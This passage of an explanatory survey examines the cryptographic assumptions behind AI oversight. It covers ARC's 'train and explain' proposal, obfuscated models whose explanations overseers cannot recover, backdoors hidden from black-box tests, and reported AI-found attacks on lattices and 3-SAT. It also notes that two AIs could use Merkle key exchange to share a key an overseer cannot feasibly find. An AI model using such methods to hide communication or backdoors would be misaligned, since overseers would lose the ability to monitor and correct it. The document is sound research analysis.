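The principle resembles an older question about whether algorithms need randomness. BPP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may toss coins and occasionally make errors. In 1997, Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that P = BPP if some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of exponential size. Their proof turns the hard problem into a pseudorandom generator with so few seeds that an algorithm can try them all. The algorithm can then estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 by running it on each of the generator's outputs, without tossing coins.

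This would not establish ARC's principle. Averaging over pseudorandom inputs still assumes that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. It may also take polynomially longer than sampling, while ARC allows only a constant factor. On the other hand, ARC's estimator is given an explanation to help it, and may even choose at random which parts of a model to examine.

### Obfuscated models and explanations learned during training

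The main objection is that the explanation may be infeasible to find. Suppose someone obfuscates a program whose behaviour has a simple explanation. The original program, its explanation and the obfuscator's random bits together explain the obfuscated program, because anyone who has them can rerun the obfuscator and check that it produces the same code. But in Obfustopia, an overseer who has only the obfuscated code may have no feasible way to recover them. The same could be true of an overseer who has only a model's weights.

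The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responds by proposing to learn the explanation while the model learns. Under the "train and explain" version of its principle, every training algorithm should have a corresponding explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes about as long and produces a good enough explanation. Whenever the model learned a new fact or rule of thumb, the explaining algorithm would add it to the explanation. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

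If this works, whether the overseer has to be present during training depends on whether one-way functions exist. If they don't, an overseer who has the training program could invert it, as in the test for backdoors, then rerun the training and build the explanation as it runs. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, where they do exist, inverting the program may be impossible, and the overseer would then need a record of the original training.

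Nobody has yet shown that the reply works for realistic models. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, of which only the second is trained, but it had not solved even that case. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". The reply also offers little protection against a component that someone obfuscated before training began, because the training record would contain only the obfuscated version.

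In "train and explain", the estimator does not check the explanation, so a developer could give an outside auditor a false one. The auditor would have to watch the training or ask for a proof that the developer ran the explaining algorithm correctly, and proofs of training are still very slow to produce.

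## How well supported the assumptions are

Nobody has proved that learning with errors (LWE), or any other problem cryptographers rely on, is hard, so the evidence is indirect. The most obvious kind is a record of failed attacks, but its value depends on how many people tried and for how long. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a public-key scheme, in about an hour on one processor core, although cryptographers had studied the ideas behind it for about ten years.

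Announced attacks can be wrong too. In May 2026 a paper claimed to break ML-KEM, the US standard for exchanging keys, which relies on a form of LWE. *A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (2026) reports that two experts confirmed fatal flaws in the attack. For example, the attack's target was the same for every secret key, so reaching it could not reveal the key.

In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier about why people believe hardness conjectures. Besides his own opinion, he had two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had failed to solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and an efficient algorithm for one would solve them all. He had only the first kind of reason for three other conjectures, and AI systems had refuted all three by the time he published the note. (A fourth,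 the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.) One of the three was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n takes about n² steps, but Anthropic found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992.

This weakens the argument from failed attempts only slightly. The conjecture was that nobody could improve the exponent at all, and cryptography rarely depends on so precise a claim. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% below n².

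### Reductions from worst-case lattice problems

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, like the points of a grid in many dimensions. Finding a short vector in a lattice seems to be hard when the given basis vectors are long. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that certain random instances of a lattice problem are at least as hard as approximating short vectors in every lattice, even the hardest.

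In the random problem, one receives a random matrix of numbers modulo q and has to find a small combination of its columns that adds up to zero. A method for solving this can also be used to find short vectors in any lattice. One starts with long lattice vectors and uses them to draw random points, each of which yields a column of numbers that looks uniformly random. The method finds a small combination of these columns that adds up to zero, and the same combination of the points gives a shorter lattice vector. Repeating this shortens the vectors further, up to a limit.

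In 2005 Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for LWE, except that his reduction needs a quantum computer. An efficient method for solving random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice. Chris Peikert later found a classical reduction for some versions of LWE.

These theorems rule out one way an assumption can fail, which is that hard instances exist but the random ones people use are easy. They do not base cryptography on P ≠ NP. The lattice problems in question ask only for an approximation, one rough enough that the problems are in both NP and coNP. If they were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to NP. An efficient algorithm for them would therefore break the cryptography based on these problems but would not settle whether P = NP.

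### One-way functions and short programs

In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a single natural problem is hard on average. The problem is to compute Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x and t is a fixed polynomial slightly larger than n. Hard on average here means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets Kᵗ(x) wrong on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of n-bit strings, for all large enough n.

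One direction uses a function f that takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for t steps, and outputs the length and what the program printed. Someone who could invert f could find the shortest program for an n-bit string x by running the inverter on x with lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. The inverter might fail on some strings. But every x has a program not much longer than x that just prints it, so f produces every x with probability not much smaller than 2⁻ⁿ. If the strings on which the inverter fails are rare among f's outputs, they must therefore also be rare among all n-bit strings.

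For the other direction, suppose one-way functions exist, which implies that pseudorandom generators do too. A generator's outputs have short programs, while most random strings don't, so an algorithm for Kᵗ could tell the two apart. But the algorithm might fail on exactly the generator's outputs, which are usually a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass built a special kind of generator whose outputs are common enough to prevent this.

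An equivalence like this gives researchers one problem to attack, but it doesn't make one-way functions more likely to exist. Some attacks have made limited progress. *The Non-Uniform Perebor Conjecture for Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity is False* (Mazor and Pass, 2023) proves that a circuit of size about 2^(4n/5) can invert any efficient function on n bits, which is far less than the 2ⁿ of brute force but still exponential.

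### Attempts to rule out Heuristica and Pessiland

The same measure, Kᵗ, is central to attempts to rule out Heuristica. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if NP is easy on average, an efficient algorithm can approximate Kᵗ for every string, not just most. A proof that this approximation is NP-hard would rule out Heuristica, because NP would then be easy in the worst case whenever it is easy on average. Hirahara has since proved NP-hardness for related problems about learning programs, but not for this one.

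Hirahara had to avoid a barrier that Bogdanov and Trevisan had found for reductions that treat the average-case solver as a black box and choose all their queries in advance. If such a reduction could solve an NP-complete problem in the worst case using a solver for an NP problem on average, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Hirahara's proof avoids the barrier by also using the fact that the solver is an efficient program.

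In 2021 Hirahara proved that the polynomial hierarchy is hard on average if some problem in it takes more than 2^O(n/log n) steps in the worst case. It would be better to assume only that the problem takes more than polynomial time, but Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima found an oracle showing that proof techniques that work relative to every oracle cannot lower the bound much.

In 2022, Hirahara and Rahul Santhanam ruled out a variant of Pessiland, the possible world where NP is hard on average but there are no one-way functions. In their variant, the polynomial hierarchy takes the place of efficient computation. They proved that if the hierarchy is hard on average, then there are pseudorandom generators computable with the power of the hierarchy. Cryptography, however, needs generators that an ordinary computer can run.

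### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses contain at most three variables each, such as "a or b or not c". In 1999 Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own less than six hours later, according to the timeline by Kanno, in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*. Both algorithms take time

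2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √log n. This factor tends to zero as n grows, though extremely slowly, so for any c > 0 the exponent eventually falls below cn.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with the formula

(a or b) and (b or c)

which five of the eight possible assignments satisfy. Since the clauses share b, one can't count their solutions separately and multiply. The method replaces b in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)b + Tc, where T is an adjustable number. It gives each clause a score, which is 1 for true and 0 for false when the inputs are bits, then multiplies the scores and adds up the products for all eight assignments. The total is 5 − 2T.

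At T = 1 the second clause becomes "c or c" and no longer shares a variable with the first, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is a straight line in T, so this value and the slope, −2, give the count at T = 0, which is 5. For a large formula, the algorithm works at values of T where the formula almost splits into small pieces, and reconstructs a more complicated curve. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

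Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026) describes it in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

The refutation leaves open which of Impagliazzo's worlds we live in, because the new running time is still far above every polynomial. Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT requires too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives the example of problems whose solution must be a connected set of points in a network. The natural translation needs about n log n variables, so the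 new bound is no longer below 2ⁿ.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose falling back from ETH to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. They show that many results derived from ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

The pseudorandom codes behind some robust watermarks need even less hardness. One version assumes that learning parity with noise (LPN) resists algorithms that take 2^O(√n) steps. For n equal to a million, √n is 1,000, while the exponent in the new 3-SAT bound is about 700,000 if the hidden constant is 1. The new algorithm also doesn't carry over easily to LPN. Each LPN equation adds up about n/2 secret bits, and translating n equations directly into 3-SAT produces on the order of n² variables, so trying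 all 2ⁿ secrets would be faster than running the new algorithm on the translation.

### Quantum attacks on structured lattices

Anthropic's results of 30 November 2026 are closer to the assumptions that oversight methods use. An ordinary LWE instance with 256 equations in 256 unknowns has 65,536 random coefficients. Most practical schemes save space and time by using structured lattices, in which the first row of 256 coefficients determines the rest, because each later row is a shifted copy of the one before, with a sign changed. Such a block has degree n = 256. A scheme can combine several blocks in each equation, and the number of blocks, k, is the rank.

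An Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured problems in about

n^(poly(k) · log n)

steps, where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, calls this quasi-polynomial, meaning slightly slower than polynomial when k is fixed. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that the structured versions of LWE, called Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

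Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream schemes of either kind. Its other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. An AI's failure to find an attack is stronger evidence the harder it searched, so CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

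The theorems about oversight mostly rely on assumptions about unstructured lattices. The white-box backdoor in random Fourier features relies on a continuous form of ordinary LWE. Ordinary LWE is also enough to construct short arguments for polynomial-time computations that are secure without a random oracle. The constructions of transferable attacks need fully homomorphic encryption, which cryptographers can build from either kind of lattice, though the fastest versions use structured ones. The quantum attack therefore threatens efficient implementations more than the theorems.

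Algorithms for unstructured LWE have also improved. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm that takes 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) steps. It works if the errors are very small, or if the modulus is larger than any polynomial in n. This is still far from polynomial time.

### Classical attacks that grew out of the refutation

The methods that refuted ETH have also led to classical attacks on cryptography. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, ChatGPT and Smart (2026) write Ring-LWE with secret bits as a network of tables and apply OpenAI's theorem to it. The repeated rows keep this network small enough for the attack to run in slightly subexponential time when the errors are not too large. The attack depends on OpenAI's theorem, and ChatGPT and Smart cannot name a practical size at which it beats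 older methods.

Researchers in Bochum used the refutation to compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves, the problem that protects much of today's internet traffic. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, gives the expected time for a b-bit curve as

2^O(b / (log b)^¼)

Earlier general methods took exponential time, or about 2¹²⁸ operations for P-256, a widely used curve. A team at Zhejiang University then described a version that uses no randomness. Kanno applied its procedure to P-256 and found that a single step would take far more computation than the standard attack.

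### HAWK, and discoveries that nobody has published

The attack on HAWK in July 2026 was more worrying because it reduced the security of a specific scheme at its intended size. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering HAWK, a signature scheme based on structured lattices, as a standard, and in May had asked for further study of its assumptions. On 28 July Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found a better way to recover HAWK's secret keys. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, reports that this method lowers the estimated security of HAWK-512 from 128 bits to at most 108, and perhaps to 81. A loss of 20 bits leaves an attacker with about a millionth of the work, although 2¹⁰⁸ operations are still out of reach. HAWK stopped being a NIST candidate on 29 July, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

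Other discoveries remain secret. On 2 December, US authorities said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography now in use, and the National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum schemes, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, notes that these findings are separate from Anthropic's lattice papers and that the authorities saw no immediate and widespread threat. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others supported the NSA's call.

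kjfriedo suggests that the Bochum algorithm could explain why the NSA now accepts only curves larger than P-256, but this is speculation. The published papers contain no attack on P-256 that anyone could carry out.

Secrecy makes the record of failed attacks harder to interpret. Four days before the warning, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gave a reason to doubt the rumour that AI companies were withholding dangerous results. He argued that proving theorems people already believe does not break codes, and that an attack requires a new idea. The companies now appear to have had unpublished results. An outsider who sees no published attack on a scheme can no longer be as sure that nobody has found one.

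### How large a problem has to be

Asymptotic results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, and they may start to matter only at sizes far beyond any practical problem. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. The proof guarantees an improvement over trying every assignment only when the total number of variables and clauses takes more than a billion binary digits to write.

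Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm does better than the best older methods, but only on extremely large inputs. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved it and calculated when it would overtake them. If there are as many clauses as variables, this happens at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. For general 3-SAT, he estimates that it happens at 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan can gain anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so better constants would not be enough to make it practical.

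The lattice attack is also far from practical. If the exponent in its running time were only log₂ n, a degree of 256 would give 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps, which is within reach of a very large computing effort. The actual number of operations also depends on the rank and large constants, and CIRG puts it far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest version of ML-KEM. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, points out that the standards use degrees of only 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM also reaches higher security levels by raising the rank while keeping the degree at 256, so it doesn't use the kind of growth that the new formula describes. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon.

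An overseer faces one model and has a fixed amount of computing power, so a theorem about polynomial time is of little use by itself. A function can meet the definition of one-way and still be easy to invert at every input size anyone will ever use. Conversely, an algorithm that proves P = NP could be too slow to help. Deciding whether a 128-bit watermark key is long enough requires an estimate of how much computation the best known attack needs at that length.

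Even a polynomial advantage can defeat an overseer with fixed computing power. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) studies cryptography that only has to resist attackers with moderate polynomial time. The oldest example is Ralph Merkle's method for two parties to agree on a key in public. If they do N steps of work, an eavesdropper needs about N², assuming a random oracle. Two AIs that each did a trillion steps of work could share a key that would take an overseer on the order of 10²⁴ steps to find. Such a key exchange would not count as public-key cryptography in Impagliazzo's classification, so it could happen even in Minicrypt.

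### The assumptions behind obfuscation

Cryptographers long had to base indistinguishability obfuscation on new assumptions, many of which others soon broke. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built it from four assumptions that researchers had already studied for other purposes:

- LWE is hard.
- A version of LPN that uses large numbers instead of bits is hard.
- There are pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.
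- A problem related to discrete logarithms is hard on elliptic curves with a pairing, an operation that lets one multiply two hidden numbers once.

All four assumptions have to hold even against attackers with slightly subexponential time. Jain, Lin and Sahai later removed the need for LWE, and in 2024 Seyoon Ragavan, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan replaced the assumption about generators with another variant of LPN. *Praxis* (2026) describes the assumptions behind obfuscation as well-founded.

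Pairings are the weak point, because a large quantum computer could break the pairing assumption by using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to calculate discrete logarithms. Researchers have tried to replace pairings with lattices, but this requires less familiar assumptions. *Praxis* notes that some lattice proposals for witness encryption, a weaker relative of obfuscation, rely on "evasive LWE", an assumption with known counterexamples.

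A quantum computer would remove the best reason to believe that obfuscation is possible, though it would not prove it impossible. The theorems about backdoors in obfuscated networks, and about circuits that no efficient defender can protect, therefore rest on less certain assumptions than theorems that need only one-way functions.

### Which assumptions to rely on

Cryptographers and commentators disagree about how AI will affect cryptography. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that public-key encryption depends on "shaky math assumptions" that AI might overturn. Goldwasser thinks AI will strengthen cryptography, because confidence should come from surviving scrutiny and not from an absence of attacks. She has a commercial interest in the question, having co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption. But the lattice papers give her view some support,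 because the project that found an attack on structured lattices also gave researchers more reason to trust unstructured ones.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at attacking codes, because the world is just choosing its post-quantum schemes, unless AI breaks all the hard problems or we live in Minicrypt. In Minicrypt, scrutiny would eventually break every public-key scheme.

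Several experts expect symmetric cryptography, in which both sides share a secret key, to resist attack better. Cook repeats Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography mixes mathematics and muddle, and that without the muddle an attacker can use the mathematics against you. Ciphers such as AES are mostly muddle. Aumasson argues that their designers remove any pattern that a clever idea could exploit, and that people have already explored most ways of attacking them. Claude Mythos improved an attack on a version of AES with seven rounds of scrambling, but found nothing against the full ten-round cipher.

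Nobody has proved a theorem like Ajtai's or Regev's for AES, which lacks the structure that makes such theorems possible for lattices. The case for AES's security therefore consists almost entirely of failed attacks. But lattices' structure is also something that attackers can try to exploit.

A scheme can be flawed even if the assumption it rests on is sound. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, and every failure was in what the designers had built on the assumption. One was a voting protocol that failed to stop voters from proving how they had voted. Aumasson used language models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from a leading 2026 conference, and they found problems in most of them, though a faulty proof doesn't mean the result is false.

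An overseer who wants to assume as little as possible can use tools that need only one-way functions or good hash functions. A company can sign provenance records with hash-based signatures, which NIST has already standardized, and build a simple watermark from a symmetric cipher. But a malicious trainer could use the same signatures to hide a backdoor from black-box tests, even if AI broke all public-key cryptography.
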